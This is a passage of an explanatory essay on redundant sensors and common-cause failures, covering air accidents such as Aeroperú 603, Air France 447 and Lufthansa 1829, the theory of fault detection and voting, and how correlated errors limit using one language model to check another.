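The altimeters had followed the climb with a delay, but their readings fell by only about 2,500 feet as the aircraft descended from about 13,000 feet to the sea. A steady leak would have brought the readings down much further. The tape may have acted like a crude valve. In a climb, the higher pressure inside the port pushes the tape outwards and lets air escape, but in a descent the outside air presses the tape against the hole.

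### The channels that were right

Tests after the accident showed that the radio altimeters, stall warning and ground proximity system had been working normally. The table lists them alongside the sources that shared the fault.

| Source | What it depended on | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Three altimeters | Static ports | No |
| Three airspeed indicators | Static ports and pitot tubes | No |
| Alternate air data source | The other side's static ports | No |
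| Overspeed warning | Airspeed from an air data computer | No |
| Controller's altitude | The aircraft's transponder, fed from the static ports | No |
| Controller's ground speed | Movement of the radar echo | Yes |
| Radio altimeter | Radio echo from the sea | Yes |
| "Too low, terrain" warning | Radio altimeter, with a threshold that varies with airspeed | Yes |
| Stick shaker | Angle-of-attack vanes | Yes |

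The terrain warning was not completely independent of the airspeed reading. In the manual that Albright quotes, the height at which the warning sounds rises from 500 feet at 190 knots to 1,000 feet at 250 knots, so a falsely high airspeed reading could have triggered it a few hundred feet early. That error is trivial compared with the altimeters' error of more than 9,000 feet.

The radio altimeter offered the simplest way to detect the error. It worked only below about 2,500 feet, so its display would have been blank for much of the flight. Once it showed any number, the crew could rule out an altitude of 9,700 feet over the sea without knowing how radio and barometric altimeters compare in accuracy.

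Ladkin relays an early press account, a November 1996 article in *Aviation Week*, in which the pilots worked out that the static system was giving false readings and flew back towards Lima at 1,500 feet on the radio altimeter, until the controller's report of 9,000 feet misled them into descending. But the official findings, which Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, list as a contributing cause that the captain did not follow the procedure for ground proximity alarms and did not notice the radio altimeters, which would have let him discard the readings he thought fictitious. They also fault the first officer for not warning the captain more forcefully about the alarms. The principal cause was that neither the maintenance staff nor the crew found the tape.

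These judgements fairly describe what would have saved the aircraft, but they make the pilots' task sound easier than it was. The crew had to work out which of several contradictory alarms were real, at night, while an apparently independent person kept confirming the wrong height. A FlightGlobal editorial expressed sympathy for them and contrasted them with Birgenair's crew, whose working sensors still gave them all the information they needed.

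The crew had, or could have created, other independent sources. Ladkin collected suggestions that pilots and engineers sent to aviation magazines after the crash. One was to hold 1,500 feet on the radio altimeter and fly by attitude and engine power. Another was to release the cabin pressure so that the cabin altimeter would show the outside pressure without using the static ports. A third was to break the glass of an instrument to open its static line to the cabin, but when another reader had once tried this, the axe bounced off and broke his only artificial horizon.

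At 00:59:55 the first officer asked whether another aircraft could come up and guide them, and the controller found a Boeing 707 that was about to leave for Santiago. The 707's altimeters would have had their own static ports, so a pilot flying alongside could have read out a true height. Flight 603 hit the sea before the 707 could reach it.

The investigators made 34 recommendations. They asked Boeing for a caution that speed and altitude were unreliable, a procedure for losing all the pressure instruments, and systems that would not sound the overspeed and stall warnings together. The last is difficult because a computer that silences one of two contradictory alarms must first determine which is false, and on this flight that would have meant relying on the vanes over the airspeed. The investigators also wanted Lima's controllers to practise in the pilot's role to learn which information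 could confuse a crew. A controller who knew where his altitude figure came from could have told the pilots that they couldn't use it to check their altimeters.

Agreement is evidence only if the sources are independent. The transponder would have matched the altimeters at any height, so the match could not show how high the aircraft was. Albright ran into a smaller version of this problem while writing about the accident. He asked three AI models whether a "too low, terrain" warning could sound over water, and all three gave the same wrong answer, that it could not. He found the error by reading the manual. Models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, so three matching answers may be little better evidence than one.

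## Other accidents in which sensors were compared, or could have been

The Aeroperú crew compared altimeters that were all wrong. In 2014, the computers of an Airbus over Spain compared three sensors and rejected the only one that was right.

### Two frozen vanes against one working vane

Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, near 19,500 feet and at −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives their readings as between 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. Those are ordinary angles for a climb, so the fault went unnoticed and the flight continued normally for several minutes.

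The A321's flight control computers guard against a stall by lowering the nose when the angle of attack passes a limit, which falls as the aircraft gets faster. The pilots noticed odd markings on the speed scale, and the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. By then the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, but the computers were still using a frozen angle-of-attack reading of 4.5 degrees, so the protection activated and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled the aircraft at 27,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour.

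The computers compared the vanes by checking each value against the mean of all three. If two vanes are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5. The correct vane differs from the mean by two degrees and the stuck vanes by only one, so the correct vane fails the test first. On this flight the computers rejected the correct vane 62 seconds after the autopilot went off, which was too late to have caused the dive. As long as the first two vanes' data units were available, the computers used only those two vanes in their calculations, so the third had no influence on the protection.

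The rejection then misled the airline's technicians. The fault report listed the third vane, so they suggested looking up the three readings and, if necessary, turning off that vane's data unit. The crew turned it off, but nothing changed. After reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote that the other two vanes might be frozen. The crew turned off the data unit for one of them, which disabled the protection, and the autopilot worked again. A healthy vane moves whenever speed or attitude changes, so a reading that never changes is suspicious even when a second vane shows nearly the same number.

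The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier flight, out of Perpignan in France, on which the same two vanes stopped moving because water that had got into them during rinsing three days before froze at altitude. A month after the Lufthansa incident, Europe's aviation regulator made mandatory a new Airbus emergency procedure that told crews to turn off two of the three data units. Doing so removes the protection that was acting on the bad vanes' readings, although it doesn't identify the good vane. A pilot can fly the aircraft without that protection.

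### Air France 447: the comparison worked

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its three pitot probes fed separate speed calculations, but all three probes passed through the same cloud. According to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals at high altitude can collect inside a heated probe faster than the heater can clear them, usually for a minute or two. The pressure in the probe then drops towards static pressure, and the indicated speed falls sharply. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several channels wrong together.

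The ice affected the probes unequally, unlike the tape over the ports on Aeroperú 603, so the speeds disagreed and the computers could detect the fault. The A330's flight control computers also checked whether the rate of change was plausible, and stopped relying on a speed that fell by more than 30 knots in one second. Such a fall would mean a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner in cruise can produce.

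At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The captain was out of the cockpit on his rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said "we've lost the speeds". The fault was obvious, the automation had stopped using the false values, and the crew knew what had failed.

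The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed 3,000 feet while its actual speed fell. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displays again showed the same, correct speed of 185 knots. By then the stall warning was sounding, and the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

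The stall warning also became misleading. The 757's stick shaker worked without airspeed data, but the A330's warning used only angle-of-attack values that the computers treated as valid, and they rejected all of them at very low measured speeds. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall.

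The automation on this flight quickly and correctly detected the bad airspeed data, but the aircraft still crashed because control passed to two surprised pilots flying by hand, at night and in turbulence. Withdrawing a bad input only helps if whoever takes over can do the job without it. The crew did have some training for this, since according to the BEA all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed during the 2008–09 training season.

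### Second sensors that nobody used

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and an automatic system called MCAS that moved the tail surfaces to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single vane, which made it vulnerable to an error in that vane. The vane was miscalibrated, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

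The aircraft was also supposed to warn its pilots when the two vanes disagreed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that this alert was not working, and that without it crews could not log the faulty vane for mechanics to fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019 after the same kind of failure. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare the readings from both vanes.

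Comparing two vanes cannot identify the faulty one, but this hardly matters for MCAS. If the vanes disagree, the system can stay off, because the aircraft flies without it. Comparing two channels is most useful where the system can safely do nothing. The Lufthansa protection could also safely do nothing, but this was much less true of Air France's autopilot.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground even though it had a second source of position and a comparison alarm. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* describes how the ship, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, struck a shoal near Nantucket on 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

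About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite receiver's antenna cable had come apart. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading, speed and the time elapsed. It marked its output as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for that mark. According to BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, the change also set off a brief alarm on the bridge, which went unnoticed, and a small "DR" appeared on the receiver's display. Over the next 34 hours or so, wind and current carried the ship off course at an average of about half a knot.

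The autopilot also had a cross-check. According to the NTSB, it calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the satellite position was more than 200 metres away. This was a reasonable test while the receiver had a real satellite fix. But within an hour of the ship leaving port, a loose cable left the receiver doing dead reckoning as well. The check was then no longer independent, because both calculations left out wind and current and would have drifted away from the true position together.

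The ship carried a separate receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, and the NTSB expected it to have been reasonably accurate in those waters. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the officer on watch before the grounding thought of Loran as a backup and did not use it to verify the satellite position. A receiver used only as a backup helps only after the crew knows the main one has failed. Somebody has to compare the two while both seem to be working to catch a fault that gives no obvious sign.

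Software for AI agents can repeat the mistake made on the *Royal Majesty*. A database may return an old stored value with a field that marks it as out of date. If the harness passes on the value without that field, the model has no way to detect that the value is out of date.

### Accra: the right diagnosis and a second surprise

The FAA contrasts Birgenair with the 757 that left Accra in 2009, whose captain recognized the faulty airspeed, switched to the alternate source and later landed uneventfully. The investigators' report, AAIB's *Boeing 757-258, G-STRZ* (2009), is less reassuring. It shows that the crew had more help than Birgenair's. Below 400 feet, an "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" message appeared alongside the two puzzling advisories. The captain gave control to the co-pilot, whose indicator was working. A company engineer on board had seen the same messages some months earlier, when an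 insect had blocked the left pitot tube of another aircraft.

The crew identified the bad channel early and correctly, but they did not know everything that was connected to it, and the flight management computers' later nose-up command surprised the captain. The co-pilot, who was watching the climb rate and airspeed, prevented a stall by acting on them before anyone could explain the fault. When the co-pilot pushed the control column forward, the captain felt it move and thought a stick pusher had operated, a device that lowers the nose automatically and that the 757 doesn't have. The captain lowered the nose further, and the descent briefly reached 6,919 feet per minute before the pilots established who was flying.

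Engineers can also identify the faulty channel correctly but replace the wrong part of it. The FAA's list of related cases includes an Etihad A330 at Brisbane in November 2013. The crew abandoned a take-off when the captain's airspeed indication failed, and engineers replaced the computer that calculated it. The indication was wrong again on the next take-off, but the crew noticed too late to stop. They returned safely, and an inspection found the captain's pitot probe almost completely blocked with what looked like a mud-dauber nest.

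### Alerts, known settings and computed airspeed

After Birgenair, Boeing added two caution messages to the 757, "IAS DISAGREE" for indicated airspeed and "ALT DISAGREE" for altitude. Unlike the old advisories, these messages state which readings disagree. Boeing also wrote an "Airspeed Unreliable" checklist, and the FAA says all other Boeing models eventually got some form of it.

These measures have had mixed results in later incidents. The AAIB investigated a 737 incident in which the first officer's pitot heater had failed, and the crew followed the new checklists and landed normally. In 2019, false airspeeds on a 747 bound for Phoenix set off both overspeed and stall warnings. AAIB investigators found that the crew used the right procedure but also carried out an unnecessary stall recovery. In 2018, 22 years after Birgenair, another 757 had a blocked pitot tube. Investigators concluded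 that the disagreeing speeds and the cockpit messages had not helped the crew diagnose the fault, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 757-28A (WL) G-OOBA, Friday 14 September 2018*. Disagreement alerts also stay off when every channel is wrong by a similar amount.

The checklist therefore has pilots set a nose angle and engine thrust, which they can do without knowing the airspeed. At a given weight and altitude, an aircraft with a fixed nose angle and thrust settles at one speed. If the pilots set a combination from the table in their handbook, the aircraft will soon be flying at a safe speed, whatever the indicators show. Gyroscopes measure the nose angle and engine instruments measure the thrust, so a blocked pitot tube affects neither reading. Air France 447 had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and holding roughly that angle and the existing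 thrust would have kept it flying safely during the half minute of false speed readings.

Pilots can use the same table to test the airspeed indicator. The Lufthansa crew compared their indicated speed with the value listed for their nose angle and thrust, found it was correct, and could rule out the airspeed as the source of their trouble.

Ice can also falsify the thrust reading. The FAA lists Air Florida flight 90, a 737 that crashed in Washington in 1982. Snow and ice had probably plugged the pressure probes in both engines, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. A crew using known settings in such weather would need to check that the engines' other readings agreed.

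A computer can also work out the airspeed without a pitot tube. In level flight the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on speed and on the angle of attack, which gives

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho_0\,S\,C_L(\alpha)}}$$

where $W$ is the weight, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack $\alpha$ until the wing stalls. With the sea-level density $\rho_0$, the result is close to the indicated airspeed. In turns and pull-ups the computer multiplies the weight by the load that the accelerometers measure. The Boeing 787 can show pilots an airspeed computed from the angle of attack and inertial data, and Airbus has offered a backup speed scale that takes its markings from the angle of attack.

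The equation also shows how implausible some false readings are. For Air France 447 to stay level at 60 knots instead of 275, its wing would have needed a lift coefficient about 20 times higher, which no wing can reach. But the method relies on the vanes, and if one froze, as on the Lufthansa flight, $\alpha$ would stay constant and the computed speed would hardly change in level flight, however fast the aircraft was going. The method is still a good check on a pitot tube, because insects and tape on the fuselage don't usually disable the vanes too.

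### The 737 MAX's new vane monitors

The 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack vanes, and a fault in one can also corrupt the displayed airspeed and altitude, because the aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct both. Boeing's solution is the enhanced angle-of-attack system, which a US law calls "synthetic" and Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* described as a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) suggests it is more like a set of plausibility checks on the two existing vanes.

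Five software monitors compare each vane's behaviour with what is physically expected at that point in the flight. A vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose lifts at take-off, then return to near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. If a bird hits a vane, the vane may jump to a very high angle and its anti-ice heater may lose current. If a vane fails one of these tests, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" with the side of the faulty vane. Because the monitors test each vane separately, they can identify the faulty one, which is usually difficult with only two channels.

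Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and reported that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This evidence is useful and much broader than a handful of accidents. However, such a search can only find failures that leave a recognizable trace in the data, and the article does not give the number of failures found or how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane.

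The upgrade includes the switch that Canada's regulator had demanded for silencing the stick shaker. The shaker gave a false and distracting warning on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, but on Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603 its warning was the one the crews most needed to believe. Whether the switch helps will depend on how well pilots can tell a false warning from a real one, which the "AOA FAIL" message should make easier.

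The 737-10 is the first aircraft type with the system. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Eight years after Lion Air 610, most of the 737 MAX fleet still lacks the system. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* describes two legal deadlines for aircraft registered in the United States, set at one and three years after the 737-10's certification. Every new 737 MAX must have the system from October 2027, and no airline may fly an older one without it after October 2029.

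### What accident reports can't show

Some faults recur long after the industry has learned about them. The Qantas 787 with taped engine-cowling ports flew from Melbourne to Los Angeles in September 2021, almost 25 years after Aeroperú 603. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *787's covered fan cowl static ports* (2022), the instructions for parking the aircraft linked to Boeing's procedure for covering the ports, but the instructions for returning it to service did not. The second officer, who inspected the outside before the flight, was trying to hand an engineer a pitot cover he had just found on the ground, and he believed that engineers had already done their own inspection. The ports served the engine controls, so the tape reduced redundancy without affecting the pilots' instruments, and the flight was uneventful.

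That case is on record because an engineer in Los Angeles saw the tape and the bureau investigated. Nobody knows how many similar faults mechanics or pilots have caught and fixed without a report. The FAA's page on Birgenair lists 13 related cases, ten of which ended in a crash or a runway overrun. Such lists rarely include a blocked probe that a crew notices at 60 knots, so they don't show how often these faults end that way. The BFU had the same difficulty with frozen vanes. Airlines had analysed their flight data to see how often a vane had stuck, but they had used different methods, so the BFU could not yet say how likely another incident like Lufthansa 1829 was.

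Accident reports are also weak evidence that a particular check would have saved an aircraft. Investigators can establish that a correct reading was available and that the aircraft could still fly, but they can't rerun the flight with one thing changed. The FAA says only that the Birgenair accident "might have been averted" if the crew had used a correct airspeed. Air France 447's pilots had three correct airspeeds in front of them for a while and still lost the aircraft.

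Safe landings show what crews did when a check worked, but investigators often have less evidence about them. After the Accra flight, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording before anyone notified the AAIB, so the AAIB had to rely largely on the pilots' recollections of how they worked out the fault.

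## Theory: what comparing channels can detect

Each accident report describes one aircraft and one fault, which isn't enough to determine how many channels a system needs. A designer can calculate that number after deciding how many channels might fail together and how badly. Much of the theory concerns attackers who tamper with sensors, but it also applies to tubes blocked by insects or ice, because a guarantee that holds for any value an attacker might insert also holds for any value a blocked tube produces.

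### How many channels

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) describes a monitor with two outputs. The first is a yes or no for whether there is a fault (detection), and the second is a list of the corrupted parts (isolation). The monitor has isolated the fault only if the list includes every corrupted part and no others.

If we ignore noise for now and let up to $f$ of the channels measuring the same quantity give any value at all, we need $f+1$ channels to detect every error. At least one of them is correct, so any wrong value shows up as a disagreement. With only $f$ channels, all of them could be wrong and still match.

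If up to $f$ channels can be faulty, finding the correct value takes $2f+1$ channels. At least $f+1$ channels then agree on the correct value, and at most $f$ can agree on a false one. Engineers call this *masking* the fault, because the system keeps using the correct value. With $2f$ channels, the vote could split evenly, and either half could be faulty.

| Channels | Faults a comparison always detects | Faults a majority vote always masks |
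|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The designer of a three-channel system has to choose between these columns. If the system stops at any disagreement, it is safe against two faults. If it follows the majority, it can keep working through one fault, but two channels with the same wrong value will outvote the correct one, as they did on Lufthansa 1829.

Detection alone is enough when the system can safely stop, as MCAS can. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two more examples. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough. The crew could fly and land without it. Swedish State Railways also compared two programs, and turned the signals red if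 the results differed. A car on a motorway has no equally simple way to stop safely, which is one reason the car industry argues about what to do when camera and radar readings conflict.

### Residuals and thresholds

Healthy instruments never agree exactly, so a comparison needs a threshold. If two airspeed indicators each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 knots, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 2.8 knots. A healthy pair would exceed a threshold of 10 knots, like the one on Birgenair's 757, about once in 2,500 comparisons. At one comparison per second, that is a false alarm about every 40 minutes.

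The 757's check also required the difference to last five seconds. This delay removes nearly all false alarms if the random errors change from second to second, but fewer if a gust disturbs one probe for longer. It also makes the alarm slower, and a steady error of 5 knots would almost never set it off.

A *residual* is the difference between a measured value and an expected one. The expected value can come from a duplicate sensor or from *analytic redundancy*, in which a computer calculates it from other measurements and a model of the system. The Boeing 787 does this when it works out an airspeed without a pitot tube.

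A small example shows how this can isolate a fault. A wheeled robot drives in a straight line for 10 seconds, starting at 2 metres per second and accelerating at a steady 0.1 metres per second squared. It covers

$$2\times10+\tfrac{1}{2}\times0.1\times10^2=25\text{ metres}$$

A ceiling camera measures this distance directly. A wheel sensor measures an average speed of 2.5 metres per second, which also gives 25 metres. An accelerometer measures the acceleration, and the formula above combines it with the starting speed to give a third value for the distance. The model makes these three different measurements comparable.

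| Fault | Camera | Wheel sensor | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| Accelerometer reads 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 25 m | 25 m | 30 m |
| Wheel sensor reads 20% high, from just after the start | 25 m | 30 m | 25 m |
| Wheel sensor reads 20% high, from before the start | 25 m | 30 m | 29 m |

If the accelerometer fails, or the wheel sensor fails after the start, only one distance is wrong and a vote identifies the faulty sensor. But the accelerometer's calculation uses a starting speed taken from the wheel sensor, so if the wheel sensor was already wrong at the start, both distances are wrong. They then agree to within a metre, and a vote rejects the camera, which is the only correct source. A designer who didn't check where the starting speed came from would have thought the three sensors were independent.

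Models also drift. A constant accelerometer error of 0.02 metres per second squared makes the calculated distance wrong by 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute. So the threshold has to widen with time, or the robot has to restart the calculation from a fresh position every few seconds.

Control centres for power grids check many readings at once. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the standard test, which can be written as

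$$r=\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(z_i-h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is a reading, $\sigma_i$ is the size of its usual error, and $h_i(x)$ is the reading expected from physics if the grid is in state $x$. The computer finds the state that fits best, and $r$ measures the remaining misfit. If nothing is wrong and the errors are normally distributed, $r$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, for $m$ readings and $n$ unknowns. With ten readings and four unknowns, $r$ averages 6 and exceeds 16.8 in 1 percent of cases where nothing is wrong, so a threshold of 16.8 produces false alarms at that rate. With four readings and four unknowns, there are no spare readings to check against, so a state can usually fit all four perfectly and the test detects nothing.

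### When sensors measure different things

To work out how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate when its sensors measure different quantities, control theorists use the idea of *observability*. The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. A system is observable through a set of sensors if their readings over time fit only one state. For a robot moving at a constant speed, a position sensor is enough, because two positions a second apart also give the speed. A speed sensor alone would give the same readings wherever the robot started, so it isn't enough.

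The main result applies to linear systems, which follow equations of the form

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,x_t+e_t$$

The matrix $A$ turns each state into the next one, and $C$ turns a state into sensor readings. The vector $e_t$ holds the sensor errors, with an entry of zero for each healthy sensor and any value for a corrupted one. If up to $s$ sensors may be corrupted, a computer can recover the true state if and only if the system stays observable whichever $2s$ sensors are removed.

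Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved an equivalent condition and noted that it matches the one for error-correcting codes. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, stated the condition in terms of removing sensors and called it $2s$-sparse observability. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha (2015), in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, found the same condition for systems that change continuously. They had expected more than $s$ sensors to be enough, since at least one would be healthy, and were surprised to need more than $2s$.

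The factor of two is needed because two different states could both account for the readings, each with its own group of up to $s$ faulty sensors. Together, the two groups contain at most $2s$ sensors. The remaining sensors are healthy under either explanation, so they must give the same readings in both states. This can't happen if the remaining sensors are enough to make the system observable.

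The total number of sensors can be misleading. For example, a robot might have three position sensors and two speed sensors. Removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, so the robot can tolerate one corrupted sensor. Removing four may leave only a speed sensor, so the robot can't tolerate two corrupted ones, although it could if all five sensors measured the same quantity. If two position sensors read 110 metres and the third reads 100, either the pair is wrong or the third is, and the speed sensors can't show which.

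No system can recover its state if half or more of its sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost every linear system can recover its state when fewer than half are corrupted, in the sense that systems with randomly picked matrices nearly always can. Real sensors aren't random, though. A speed sensor, for example, carries no information about position, and the robot ran into this kind of exception.

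The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) concerns the difficulty of finding the largest number of sensors a system can lose and still be observable. The obvious method is to test every combination, and 20 sensors have more than a million. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the guarantee of exact recovery is for systems without noise. The engineer also needs to know $A$ and $C$, which is realistic for an aircraft or a robot arm. Nobody knows their equivalents for the results of a web search, so the theorem can't certify an AI agent's tools. The argument about rival explanations still applies to those tools. If two different sets of faulty sources would explain the same results equally well, the agent can't know which set is faulty.

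### What common causes do

All these guarantees depend on a limit to the number of faults, and common causes break such limits. If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 uses, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million. Now let 5 percent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. The probability that both fail becomes

$$(0.95\times10^{-4})^2+0.05\times10^{-4}\approx5\times10^{-6}$$

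This is 5 in a million, 500 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third identical channel would hardly change it if the same causes affected that channel too. To bring the shared failures down to 1 in 100 million, the designer would have to cut them from 5 percent of each channel's failures to 0.01 percent. Separate power supplies, different manufacturers and a second mechanic may therefore do more good than another sensor.

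Measuring the shared part is hard because joint failures are rare. Engineers would need about 300 million uses without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

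### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

At lower reliability, an experiment can show that the assumption is false. Knight and Leveson tested *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a vote among the results. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

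Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. In fact, this happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases and one California program on 936. If they had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about a third of one case, but the California program failed on all 323 cases that the Virginia program did.

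About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification didn't cause these mistakes. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

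Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The experiment covered one small problem, and its original conclusion was only that voting among programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Voting can still help, because even with ten times the expected overlap, when one program in a group of three fails, the other two could still outvote it in most cases. But the result shows that multiplying the programs' failure rates together is not a reliable way to estimate how often they will fail together.

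N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether those versions share mistakes depends partly on how alike the models are.

### A second language model as a checker

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. In one public set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33 percent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

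Random choice is a low baseline, because a question with one tempting wrong answer would produce some agreement even between models that had nothing in common, as the angle problem did between students. But whether two models agree because of the question or because of what they have in common hardly matters to someone who uses one to check the other. On the first set of questions, comparing two models' answers would have exposed the error in only 40 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

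Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make are harder to catch by comparing models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated weaker models. It also marked down better models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

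Most of the models in that study are now old, but newer work has found a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Part of that gap arises because the vote counted weaker models' answers equally with the best model's. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

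These studies measure mistakes in knowledge and reasoning. A false tool result is harder for a second model to catch, because both models receive the same false number. They could reason perfectly and independently and still agree on a wrong answer, like two controllers reading the same transponder. To catch the fault, the checker needs its own way to obtain the value.

### When most alarms are false

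A check can also fail by raising too many alarms. For a language model that judged an AI agent's query results, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured two rates: it flagged 82.4 percent of runs with a fault and 13.9 percent of runs without one. That looks like a useful detector. How far to trust a flag also depends on $p$, the share of results that are faulty to begin with:

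$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.824\,p}{0.824\,p+0.139\,(1-p)}$$

For every 10,000 results, this gives:

| Share of results that are faulty | Faulty results flagged | Good results flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,389 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82 | 1,376 | 6% |
| 25% | 2,060 | 1,043 | 66% |

If one result in a hundred is faulty, about 94 percent of the flags are false. A more sensitive detector would barely help, since catching every fault would raise the share of correct flags only from 6 to 7 percent. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13.9 percent to about 0.8 percent for half the flags to be correct. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* similarly concludes that the false-alarm rate limits how useful software that watches for break-ins on computer networks can be.

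The calculation also shows why a detector's experimental results can mislead. Researchers often plant faults in a large share of their test cases, because they need enough faults to analyze. A detector can do well in those tests and still overwhelm its users with false alarms in ordinary service, where faults are rarer.

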